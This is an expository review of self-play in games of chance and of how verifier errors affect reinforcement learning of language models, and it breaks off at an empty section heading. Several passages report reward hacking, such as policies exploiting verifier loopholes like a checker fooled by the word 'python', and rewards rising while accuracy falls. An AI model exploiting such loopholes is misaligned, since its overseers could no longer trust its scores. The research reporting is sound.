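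Provost and colleagues also claim that their public poker server cuts the number of hands needed tenfold. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) put the reduction at about thirtyfold for the same server, which would make their 5,000-hand tests as precise as 150,000 ordinary hands. A single figure is probably too simple, because the luck that remains seems to depend a great deal on how a player plays. After 5,000 hands each, the error margins that Provost and colleagues report for language models range from 3 big blinds per 100 hands to more than 25.

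The correction can change which side appears to have played better. Kim and Sandholm recall that Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, lost chips overall in a match against professionals, but AIVAT showed that it had outplayed them. The guarantee holds only if researchers fix the value function before they see the results. When Kim and Sandholm fitted one to the Pluribus hands afterwards, all 14 players appeared to have won about 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because players can only win chips from one another.

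Schmid (2021) points out in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that AIVAT is not specific to poker. However, it needs known probabilities, which are available for a deck of cards but not for most events outside games.

### What a narrow spread leaves open

A narrow spread of ratings may mean that each game contains a lot of luck, but it can have other causes. Duersch and colleagues acknowledge that if every chess player in their data had the same skill, their method would classify chess as pure chance. The spread would also look too narrow if strong players played only strong players and weak players played only weak ones.

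The rating gap between two players also depends on the length of the contest. A player who wins 54 percent of single games against an opponent is 28 Elo points ahead. If each match of 101 games counted as one result, the same player would win about 79 percent of matches, a gap of about 230 points.

Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, tried to separate luck from differences in skill. They model luck as a share of games decided by a coin toss, and measure differences in skill in levels, where a player one level higher wins 73 percent of the games that skill decides. A typical pair of online chess players was 1.17 levels apart, compared with 1.73 for international football teams. Jerdee and Newman stress that the number of levels depends on who competes, so the lower figure does not mean that chess is a shallow game. They also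 suspect that sports and games favour even contests because these are more entertaining.

Uneven contests could help distinguish luck from small differences in skill. If coin tosses decide three games in four, the worst player still beats the best 37.5 percent of the time, whereas in chess a beginner almost never beats a champion. But very uneven games are rare, and among evenly matched players, a lot of luck and a small difference in skill produce much the same results. For most of the sports and games they studied, Jerdee and Newman could not rule out that luck played no part.

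Even a perfect separation of luck from skill would describe only the players in the data. *Ludometrics* (2018) discusses a proposal to measure the skill in a game by the longest possible chain of players in which each beats the next at least 60 percent of the time. It suggests chains of 10 to 15 players for chess and two or three for the dice game Yahtzee. The chain can extend only as far as the best player available, so a stronger newcomer would lengthen it without any change to the game's rules.

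Diluted chess shows most clearly why a narrow spread of ratings does not imply a low ceiling on skill. Because coin flips decide three of every four games, even a perfect player could not average more than 62.5 percent, which is less than 90 Elo points ahead of the weakest opponent. Yet the remaining games are ordinary chess, with just as much room to find better moves, so the limit that luck puts on scores does not show how far the best human is from perfect play.

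A poker program that Provost and colleagues use, which learned by self-play, beat the 2018 champion program by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. That is almost four times what a strong professional typically wins, though against a different opponent. Small differences among human experts would therefore be weak evidence that any skill, including persuasion, has a low ceiling.

A high score can also hide weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses every game to one who notices the habit. Provost and colleagues warn that results against their program do not reveal such weaknesses, because it does not adapt to its opponents.

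## Why self-play works even in games of chance

The better player often loses at backgammon and poker, yet programs that learned these games mainly by playing against themselves have surpassed the best human players. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) reports that TD-Gammon, a neural network that began with random moves, surpassed the strongest humans once it could also look a few moves ahead. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) describes ReBeL, which learned two-player poker through self-play and beat a top professional by a statistically significant margin.

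### How TD-Gammon spreads out the luck

TD-Gammon's network looks at a backgammon position and estimates how likely each side is to win, either normally or by a double-value win called a gammon. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes how it learns:

1. The program plays both sides. After each roll of the dice, it scores every legal move and makes the one with the best expected result.
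2. It compares its estimate for the new position with its estimate for the previous one.
3. It adjusts the network so that the previous estimate would have been closer to the new one. Older estimates from the same game receive the same correction, shrunk by a factor λ for each step back.
4. When the game ends, the actual result takes the place of the new estimate.

In symbols, the update at step t is

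change in weights = α × (new estimate − old estimate) × Σ λ^(t−k) × (gradient of the estimate at step k)

where α is a small learning rate and the sum runs over all the steps so far. Programmers commonly set λ to about 0.7, so an estimate ten steps back receives less than 3 percent of the correction.

Suppose the program estimates White's chance of winning at 60 percent, and at 66 percent after the next move. The rule slightly raises the estimate for the earlier position. If White later loses to an unlikely roll on the last turn, the correction mostly affects the final few positions and barely changes the estimates for the opening. Over many games, results correct the estimates for late positions, which in turn correct those for the middle of the game and eventually the opening.

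Using the next estimate as the target, instead of the final result, removes most of the luck. In an even game, a result scored as 1 or 0 has a variance of 0.25. If the estimates are accurate, only new luck changes them, so the changes at different steps are uncorrelated and their variances add up to 0.25. A game between competent players lasts 50 to 60 steps, so the variance averages about 0.0045 per step, roughly 1/55 of the variance of the final result. With λ at 0.7, the target also includes some luck from later steps, and the fraction is closer to 1/28.

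The drawback is that the estimates are poor early in training, so the program learns from a steady target that is wrong. Only the real results at the ends of games move the whole chain of estimates closer to the true values.

Even after training, TD-Gammon's estimates of a position's value were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, which is larger than the difference between a good move and a slightly worse one. It still chose well because the positions it compared on any turn were very similar. The network misjudged them all by about the same amount, and an error shared by every option doesn't change their order.

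Tesauro had earlier trained a network called Neurogammon on games by human experts. After 200,000 games of self-play, a network given only the raw board played about as well. Adding Neurogammon's handmade descriptions of the board made the self-taught program, TD-Gammon, much stronger. In three series of 51, 38 and 40 games against leading players, TD-Gammon lost by 13, 7 and 1 points. Those series were too short to rank the program precisely, but its effect on human play is stronger evidence of its skill. For 30 years, nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls by moving a piece to an exposed point. TD-Gammon chose a different move, and its choice held up when it played out both positions thousands of times with different dice. This was not independent evidence, because the program was checking its own choice with its own play. But players who tried the new move had notable tournament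 successes, and by 1995 almost every expert had switched.

### Search that averages over chance

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, adds search to self-play. Its network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how the network is trained. Before each move, the program simulates many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions, or that have rarely been tried. The more often a move comes up in these simulations, the more likely the program is to play it. When the game ends, the rules determine the score, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's estimates towards that score and its move probabilities towards those from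 the search.

Search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so the network improves by imitating the search, and the next search starts from a better guess. A game produces only one result, but the search gives the network moves to imitate at every position. AlphaZero trained on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or 2.9 billion positions counting repeats. It overtook Stockfish after four hours, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the rest.

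For a game with dice, search can treat each roll as a branch and weight it by its probability. Suppose a bold backgammon move wins 90 percent of the time unless the opponent rolls a six, and 30 percent of the time if they do. A six appears on at least one die in 11 of 36 rolls, so the move is worth

(25/36 × 90%) + (11/36 × 30%) ≈ 72%

A safe move that wins 75 percent of the time is better than a risky one that wins less often, even if the opponent then fails to roll a six. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, 2022) describes a program that searches in this way, alternating between choosing a move and drawing one of the 21 distinct rolls. The program learns from experience how likely each roll is. It outperformed the top setting of GNUbg, an established backgammon program, while searching far fewer positions.

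Hidden cards are harder to handle because the value of an action can depend on how often a player chooses it. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors that doubles the stakes whenever either player chooses scissors. The best strategy is to play rock 40 percent of the time, paper 40 percent and scissors 20 percent. Against an opponent who plays this mix, every choice earns zero on average. A search that assumes this opponent therefore gives the same value to the best mix as to always playing rock, which other opponents could exploit.

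ReBeL solves this by searching over beliefs. For example, two players might each receive one of 52 cards without looking at it. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with every possible card, and a referee who can see the card picks an action at random using the probabilities for that card. Both players can then work out how likely each of them is to hold each card. Neither player has private information, so the game resembles chess, except that a position includes 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. Brown and colleagues point out that this game is strategically identical to the ordinary version, where players see their own cards, if the players know each other's strategies.

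Pluribus, the program for six-player poker, also plans for every hand it might hold before acting on the one it has. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* describes how it was trained with counterfactual regret minimization. After each simulated hand, the program works out how much better or worse it would have done by acting differently. It adds these differences to a running total for each action and chooses actions with higher totals more often. One lucky hand has little effect on a total over many hands. In 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals, Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands after a correction for luck, with a standard error of 2.5.

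### Exact results and cheap games

None of these programs needed a person to judge its play. Luck affected their rewards, but it favoured no player, and there was no verifier error. A policy could not learn to influence the dice in the way it may learn to impress a human judge with confident prose.

Averaging out the luck is practical because a computer can simulate the whole environment. A person playing ten games a day would need more than two and a half years to play the roughly 10,000 games needed to confirm an advantage of one percentage point. The poker program Pluribus computed its basic strategy in eight days on one server, at a cost of about $144. Tesauro expected the method to transfer less easily to financial trading, where a program may have only a fixed amount of historical data to learn from.

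When games take little compute, even a crude algorithm can cope with luck. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, made small random changes to a network and played this challenger against the current champion. At first a winning challenger simply replaced the champion, and progress soon stalled because many winners had only been lucky. Pollack and Blair then played games in pairs, with the same dice but the sides reversed, and moved the champion only 5 percent of the way towards a successful challenger. They also required more wins as training went on. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40 percent of its games against a moderately good program trained on expert preferences. That is far below TD-Gammon's later level, but it shows that self-play in backgammon can work without a sophisticated learning rule.

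### When dice help

Tesauro suggests that dice made learning easier. They forced TD-Gammon into a wide variety of positions, whereas in a game without chance, a program playing against itself may keep repeating a few lines of play and develop a terrible strategy that works only against itself. Dice also helped games between random players finish, which gave the untrained network results to learn from. They also make the chance of winning change gradually between similar positions, which is easier for a network to learn than the abrupt changes in chess.

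An experiment with the chess program KnightCap supports the point about variety. In *TDLeaf(λ)*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver let one version learn on an internet chess server, where its rating rose from 1650 to about 2110 in 308 games. Another version started from the same settings and played 600 games against itself. The version trained online then beat the self-trained version by 89 points to 11, equivalent to a gap of about 360 Elo points. It had played both people and programs online, and it faced stronger opponents as it improved because players on the server preferred evenly matched games.

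AlphaZero later succeeded at chess through self-play alone, so KnightCap's result doesn't show that self-play is unsuited to the game. KnightCap played only 600 games and had no source of randomness to vary them. AlphaZero played far more games and added noise to its search so that it would try unfamiliar moves.

Pollack and Blair doubt that randomness alone is enough to make self-play work. Monopoly also uses dice, but a player who buys the right properties early tends to keep the lead. When their backgammon network played itself, the chance of winning typically stayed between about 15 and 85 percent as long as the two sides could still block or hit each other, so nearly every decision could affect the result. An equal opponent helps in the same way. In a separate test, networks that trained against a fixed opponent learned slowly when it was much weaker or stronger than they were, while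 self-play kept the odds near even throughout.

### Where a clear result is not enough

Self-play assumes that a policy that beats its latest version has become stronger overall. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) shows how this assumption fails when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A policy that always plays rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each new version wins every game against its predecessor, but after three updates the policy is back where it started. *NeuPL* (2022) reproduced this endless cycle in an experiment. Measuring wins more accurately would not help, because the results are already exact.

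Most games mix both patterns. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any two-player zero-sum game splits into a part governed by a single scale of strength and a part made of cycles. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) found this combination in all nine games it analysed. One remedy for the cycles is to train against a mixture of many past policies, weighted so that none of them can beat the mixture on average. Balduzzi and colleagues found that this greatly outperformed ordinary self-play in a game about dividing troops between battlefields. Another remedy is to average the policy over time. The latest policy may keep switching between rock, paper and scissors, but its average can approach one third of each, which no strategy can beat on average. Counterfactual regret minimization relies on this averaging and guarantees that the average strategy becomes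 unbeatable in two-player zero-sum games.

Programs without that guarantee can be superhuman and still have serious weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an opponent to defeat KataGo, a leading Go program. The opponent could win even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, by a method involving a ring of stones. One author then learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without computer help. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, including repeated training against such attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all of them. Self-play had made KataGo excellent against the kinds of play it met in training, but the copies it trained against rarely played like these opponents.

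In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone. With more than two players, finding one may be of little use. Brown and Sandholm give the example of lemonade sellers who each pick a spot on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but if each seller picks a spot from a different equilibrium, they may end up side by side. Self-play can still do well in some games with several players, as the poker program Pluribus shows, though poker offers little scope for alliances.

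Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe, depends on conventions between players. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program by self-play on a version without messages between players. It became superhuman in a two-player variant, but in the full game it learned conventions that did not fit those of programs trained on human games, because winning against copies of itself gave it no information about which conventions people follow. A later program by much the same team also learned by self-play, but training penalised it for straying too far from human play, which supplied information that the reward lacked. Two versions of this program came first and third in the ratings from a 200-game tournament with 62 people.

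### Language models that set their own tasks

Language models can use self-play too, if something outside the model determines the result. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had one model both write and solve programming puzzles. Each puzzle gives two of three things (a short program, its input and its output), and the model has to work out the third. A Python interpreter runs the code to reject faulty puzzles and check the answers.

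The model also earns a reward for writing puzzles of the right difficulty. The reward is one minus the share of attempts that succeed, except that a puzzle with no successful attempts earns zero. With eight attempts, a puzzle solved twice earns 0.75, and one solved every time earns zero. The puzzles must therefore become harder as the model improves, much as an evenly matched opponent would. Trained without any puzzles written by people, a coding model with 7 billion parameters gained an average of 10.2 points on programming and mathematics tests. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points, and a 14-billion-parameter model gained 13.2.

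The interpreter can verify an answer, but it doesn't measure whether a puzzle was worth solving. A tedious program with many steps may earn the same difficulty reward as one that requires a new idea. The model can also practise only on puzzles it can write, so a technique that never appears in its programs gets no reward, however reliable the interpreter is.

*SPIRAL* (2025) uses the rules of simple text games to check the outcome. One of these games, Kuhn poker, has three cards and allows a single bet of one chip. When both players play perfectly, the first player loses an average of one-eighteenth of a chip per hand, so *SPIRAL* uses a separate baseline for each seat to avoid rewarding the model for having the better seat. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on this game alone improved its results by 8.6 percent in mathematics and 8.4 percent in general reasoning.

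These gains depend on habits that carry over from the game, such as working through cases or weighing probabilities. The reward measures only chips won, so it cannot favour habits that help with mathematics over those that help only with poker. Kuhn poker also has a known optimal strategy, and once a model has learned that strategy, it has nothing more to gain from playing itself. A more complex game would take longer to master, but researchers would still need separate tests to see whether further progress in the game improved anything else.

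## Verifier errors in the training of language models

The rules of a game determine who won, but an answer key can contain mistakes and a set of unit tests can miss a bug. Researchers disagree about how much such errors harm the training of language models. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reach conclusions that seem to conflict. The two studies used different models and different kinds of error, and a simple theory of random errors helps explain why both can be right.

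### Why the push is proportional to J

*Rate or Fate?* works out how GRPO responds to a verifier that makes random errors. Take a single prompt, and let p be the share of the policy's attempts that are right. The verifier accepts a share R of right attempts and a share W of wrong ones, so J = R − W. The share of all attempts that pass is

q = W + J × p

GRPO subtracts this average from every reward and divides by the standard deviation, σ = √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, a right attempt therefore has an average advantage of (R − q)/σ and a wrong one (W − q)/σ. The difference between them is

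(R − W)/σ = J/σ

The subtraction cancels the reward that right and wrong attempts collect equally often, which leaves only J. With each step, p changes in proportion to

(J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

One factor of p(1 − p) appears because GRPO can compare right attempts with wrong ones only if the policy produces both. The other appears because a given change in the odds shifts a probability most when that probability is near 50 percent.

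Everything in this expression except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is above zero, the share of right attempts rises towards 100 percent. If J is zero, the policy drifts with no systematic change. If J is below zero, wrong attempts come to dominate. The size of a positive J affects how fast the share of right attempts rises, but not the level it approaches.

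The paper estimates that training takes about twice as many steps at J = 0.5. This is compatible with the fourfold increase in trials (1/J²) implied by the statistics of noisy labels, because the theory follows the average update and ignores the chance variation around it. Halving J halves the average progress per step without reducing that variation, so doubling the number of steps to compensate also doubles the accumulated variance. To keep the variance from increasing, one would have to halve the step size and take four times the original number of steps.

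False negatives slow training especially near the end. If the verifier accepts every right answer, almost every attempt passes late in training. The standard deviation σ then shrinks along with the remaining errors, and dividing by it magnifies the few failures, so the share of wrong answers falls as 1/t², where t is the number of steps. If the verifier rejects some right answers at random, σ stays well above zero and the share of wrong answers falls only as 1/t. Cutting the remaining errors to a hundredth therefore takes ten times as many steps without false negatives and a hundred times as many with them.

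To test the theory, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran unit tests on each attempt, then flipped the results at chosen rates, independently for each attempt. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps. Before this training, the model solved 12.8 percent of separate validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong attempts accepted | Right attempts rejected | Problems solved after training |
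|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction changes at J = 0, as predicted. At J = 0.7 the policy made 73 percent of the gain it made with perfect verdicts, about what one would expect partway through training if speed is proportional to J. The experiment doesn't show that the noisy runs would catch up, because it stopped after two passes through the data.

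At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. In theory, false negatives are worse near full accuracy, but these policies were far less accurate, and by the same formula a stricter verifier works better at low accuracy. When few attempts are right, a verifier with no false positives rejects nearly every attempt, so a pass is rare and earns a large advantage. At the starting accuracy, in groups of eight, this makes the average update about a quarter stronger.

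### A hard task with a decent verifier

Real verifiers vary widely in J. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 percent of right ones, so its J was about 0.9. A language model used as the verifier accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones, so its J was about 0.5.

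Even when J is high, only a small share of rewards may go to right answers. Suppose again that a verifier accepts 90 percent of right attempts and 20 percent of wrong ones, for a J of 0.7, and that only 1 percent of attempts at a hard task are right. Out of 1,000 attempts, the verifier accepts 9 of the 10 right ones and 198 of the 990 wrong ones, so only about 4 percent of the 207 rewarded attempts are right.

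The theory still predicts success. A crude training method could discard the attempts the verifier rejects and train the policy to reproduce the remaining mixture. Each round would multiply the odds of a right answer by the ratio of the verifier's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, which is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The share of right attempts would rise from 1 percent to 4, 17, 48 and then 81 percent in four rounds, even though most of the rewards in the first two rounds would go to wrong answers.

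Small groups make this less smooth in practice. With eight attempts per prompt, only 8 percent of groups contain a right attempt, but 84 percent contain at least one that passes. Most updates therefore reinforce wrong answers that passed by chance. Over many groups these updates largely cancel out, as long as the verifier doesn't pass some wrong answers more often than others.

That condition is the theory's most fragile assumption. Suppose the 198 accepted errors are all the same wrong answer. The error rates are unchanged and J is still 0.7, but the verifier accepts this answer every time and right answers only 90 percent of the time, so the policy learns to give the wrong answer. As it does, the share of wrong attempts that pass climbs from 20 percent towards 100, and J falls towards −0.1. J measured before training reflects only the mistakes the policy was making at that point.

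Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker for arithmetic problems also accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent when the checker did not have this flaw. When a similar loophole worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, presumably because right answers were accepted more often.

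If the verifier accepts every right answer, any error it also accepts receives the same reward as a right answer, so the reward favours neither. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed which kind of answer becomes more common. The errors' share of accepted answers rises if the changes that make right answers more likely than rejected ones make accepted errors even more likely. It can also rise because accepted errors already receive much of the reward, so each update pushes harder towards them.

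The theory also assumes that the verifier's error rates stay fixed. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key that rejected 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a stronger model's. Even if it accepted every right answer from the stronger model, its J would be only 0.17. It also rejected 49 percent of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6 percent for the easiest quarter, so it rejected right answers most often where they were scarce.

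Finally, the policy must succeed some of the time, since the formula gives no change when p is zero. But the theory treats each prompt separately, and practice on easier problems may produce the first successes on harder ones.

### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that, contrary to this theory, a model can improve when trained on rewards that carry no information. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on the same problems with several different rewards. It scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500 before this training.

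| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| A right answer | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Agreement with an answer labelled as wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

These gains mostly disappeared in other model families. Llama and OLMo models usually stayed level or got worse with random or wrong rewards. The difference appears to come from what Qwen had learned before this training. Qwen initially wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. Those answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, far more often than its answers without code. After training with random or wrong rewards, more than 90 percent of its answers contained code.

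A test without any training supports this explanation. When the researchers made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4 to 64.4 percent. The same opening cut a Llama model's score from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. So a large part of Qwen's gain could come from more frequent use of a method it already had.

Shao and colleagues attribute random rewards' ability to favour the habit to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how much an update gains from changing a token's probability. With a limit of 20 percent, an update gains nothing more from raising a token that starts at 10 percent beyond 12 percent, but a token at 90 percent can rise to 100 percent without reaching its limit. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping blocks more of the upward pushes on rare tokens, so the model becomes more likely to do what it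 already tended to do. When the researchers removed clipping, the reliable gain disappeared, and separate runs got better or worse by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

Other researchers doubt that the scores measured reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames contamination, meaning that Qwen's original training data included the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. The results of Shao and colleagues on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended, fit this suspicion. Rewards for right answers had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

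The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better after training should at least beat what the untrained model achieves with a few worked examples in its prompt. Shao and colleagues found that the starting score was very sensitive to the prompt, and that even irrelevant placeholder text could raise it greatly. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they say that large gains from random rewards on Qwen need not reflect a real improvement in capability.

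### Answer keys that are really wrong

Zhu and Kang re-examined the labels that Shao and colleagues had used as wrong answers. In a first sample of 20, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had not recognised an equivalent expression. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list all valid answers, had a second model check the labels against that list, and inspected samples by hand. They removed 16.4 percent of the labels, leaving 12,769 problems with incorrect labels.

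The same Qwen model, when trained on the cleaned set of wrong labels, scored lower than a model trained on correct labels by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on the AIME math competition and 8.5 on the AMC competition. With the uncleaned labels, the gap on MATH-500 had been about 5 points. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10 percent to 9.8 at 100 percent.

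Calculating J for each question shows why. When the key is wrong, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts one particular wrong answer, so J is negative for that question, whatever its average over the dataset. These wrong answers were also easy for the policy to reach, because the same model had generated them before training. The policy collected 149 percent more reward with wrong labels than with right ones, so the worse run would have looked better to anyone watching only the reward.

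Zhu and Kang's results partly support the earlier findings of robustness, which they call invalid. The model trained entirely on wrong labels did about as well as one rewarded only for putting an answer in a box, and both beat the untrained model with one attempt per problem. With several attempts, the model trained on wrong labels solved up to 6.1 percent fewer problems than the untrained one, and its answers had become more consistent and less varied. Randomly chosen labels did more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 percent below its starting accuracy.

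The second experiment used real human mistakes in BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn questions in ordinary language into database queries. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 of its examples by hand and corrected the 372 (62 percent) that had errors. A second person checked each correction. Five models with between 32 and 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 percent lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. This is probably the best evidence of how much ordinary dataset mistakes harm training, because nobody chose their form or frequency for an experiment.

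### Errors drawn afresh each time

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, each checked by three unit tests. The model made 16 attempts each time it was given a prompt. With a fixed probability, the researchers then inverted the test results for all 16 attempts, so that passes became failures and failures became passes. They made a new random draw each time the prompt came up. When trained with correct results, the model scored 89.0 percent, averaged over two evaluations late in training. The score is mainly the average share of tests passed on 90 validation problems.

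| Groups inverted | Difference from clean training, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The intervals are based on three to six runs per setting and are wide enough to include a loss of almost three points at 20 percent. They reflect differences between training runs on the same 90 problems, so they leave out uncertainty about how the policies would do on new problems.

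Inverting a whole group is an unusually mild error. It turns every advantage into its exact opposite, so if a share e of groups is inverted, the average update before clipping keeps its direction and is multiplied by 1 − 2e. Flipping attempts separately also scrambles the order within a group. At an error rate of 10 percent, the final score was 88.3 with whole groups inverted, 86.3 with attempts flipped separately and 85.2 with individual tests flipped, compared with 88.4 for clean training. The attempt and test flips were each run only twice, so the ranking of the scores is more reliable than the size of the gaps.

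The policy could also learn correct formatting, because an answer without a proper code block always received a penalty of 0.25, even in an inverted group. With half of all groups inverted, the test results carried no information on average, yet the policies still reached a peak of about 60 percent, up from 48.7 percent before training. Some of the apparent tolerance at lower noise rates may likewise come from learning to finish the program in the required form.

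Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a verifier of 30 billion parameters, the policy finished at 86.9 percent. With one of 4 billion, it peaked early at 70.4 percent and then fell to 65.2, while the scores the verifier gave it kept rising. Both verifiers accepted more than 90 percent of correct results, but a larger share of the smaller one's acceptances were wrong. Each verifier was used in only one run and judged a different policy's answers, so the comparison can't establish which property of the verifiers caused the difference, but it does show that a high acceptance rate for correct answers isn't enough to prevent a decline.

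### What the policy learned beforehand

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested the same kind of error across different models and subjects. They replaced a chosen share of the correct answers in the answer key with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30 percent of labels wrong, most models did about as well as with a clean key. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70 percent wrong. Llama models in those subjects, and Qwen models on unfamiliar graph puzzles, began to do worse when 50 percent of labels were wrong.

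In mathematics, the Llama model's training reward rose almost as fast with a mostly wrong answer key as with a correct one. The model seemed to be memorising whatever answers earned rewards. When trained on just eight problems, it came close to its maximum reward after 55 steps, while a mathematical Qwen model took 302 steps and improved more on new problems over that time.

The Llama model's answers were more varied than Qwen's, which suggests that it didn't explore too few approaches. Rahman and colleagues used another language model to judge whether the written reasoning supported the final answer, and found that the two models differed. In mathematics, many of Llama's right answers came after reasoning that didn't justify them. If a right answer doesn't depend on the reasoning before it, rewarding it does little to strengthen reasoning that would work on other problems.

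The researchers tested whether earlier training was responsible by preparing a Llama model with 3 billion parameters in different ways before reinforcement learning. They first trained some versions on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned every version on 43,500 problems with either full worked reasoning or final solutions only. When 70 percent of labels were wrong, the version that had both the extra text and the worked reasoning improved most. Worked reasoning without the extra text brought no meaningful gain. This is good evidence that preparation affects tolerance of errors, but weaker evidence that better-supported reasoning is the cause, because the same preparation also gave the model more mathematical knowledge and practice at long solutions.

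### Why the findings differ

Verifier errors divide most clearly into resampled errors, which are drawn anew each time a prompt is graded, and persistent ones. In the experiments of Plesner and colleagues, a prompt that was graded wrongly once was usually graded correctly the next time, whereas a wrong answer in the key pushes the policy in the same wrong direction every time. Zhu and Kang's model had stopped improving by the end of its three passes through the data, which suggests that wrong labels limited how good the model could get and did not just slow its progress.

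The length of training matters more for resampled errors. With 40 percent of groups inverted, J is 0.2, and the theory predicts learning at about a fifth of the normal speed, so the 8.4-point loss may partly reflect unfinished training. Given 16 attempts per problem, those policies solved as many problems as policies trained on clean rewards, although they solved fewer on the first attempt. With 30 percent inverted, learning runs at about two-fifths of normal speed, which was apparently enough to achieve most of the improvement within the training budget.

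The same result can look robust or fragile depending on the base model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points with correct labels and 21.4 with rewards assigned by coin flip, so most of its measured gain did not depend on the labels. A loss of 9 points would leave about two-thirds of the larger gain. Rahman and colleagues asked whether the policy still improved, while Zhu and Kang asked how far it fell short of clean training. A model like this one can improve even when the shortfall is large.

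Some results don't fit the theory well. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments that inverted the rewards for some questions. With 40 percent inverted, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, close to the 75.9 percent it reached without noise. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed with 30 percent inverted, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. The formula describes small average updates on one prompt and doesn't account for whatever made that model unstable.

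False positives do not always do much harm either. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but made almost no difference to accuracy on new problems. The policy had apparently not learned an easy way to write faulty programs that passed the tests.

### Attempts at correction

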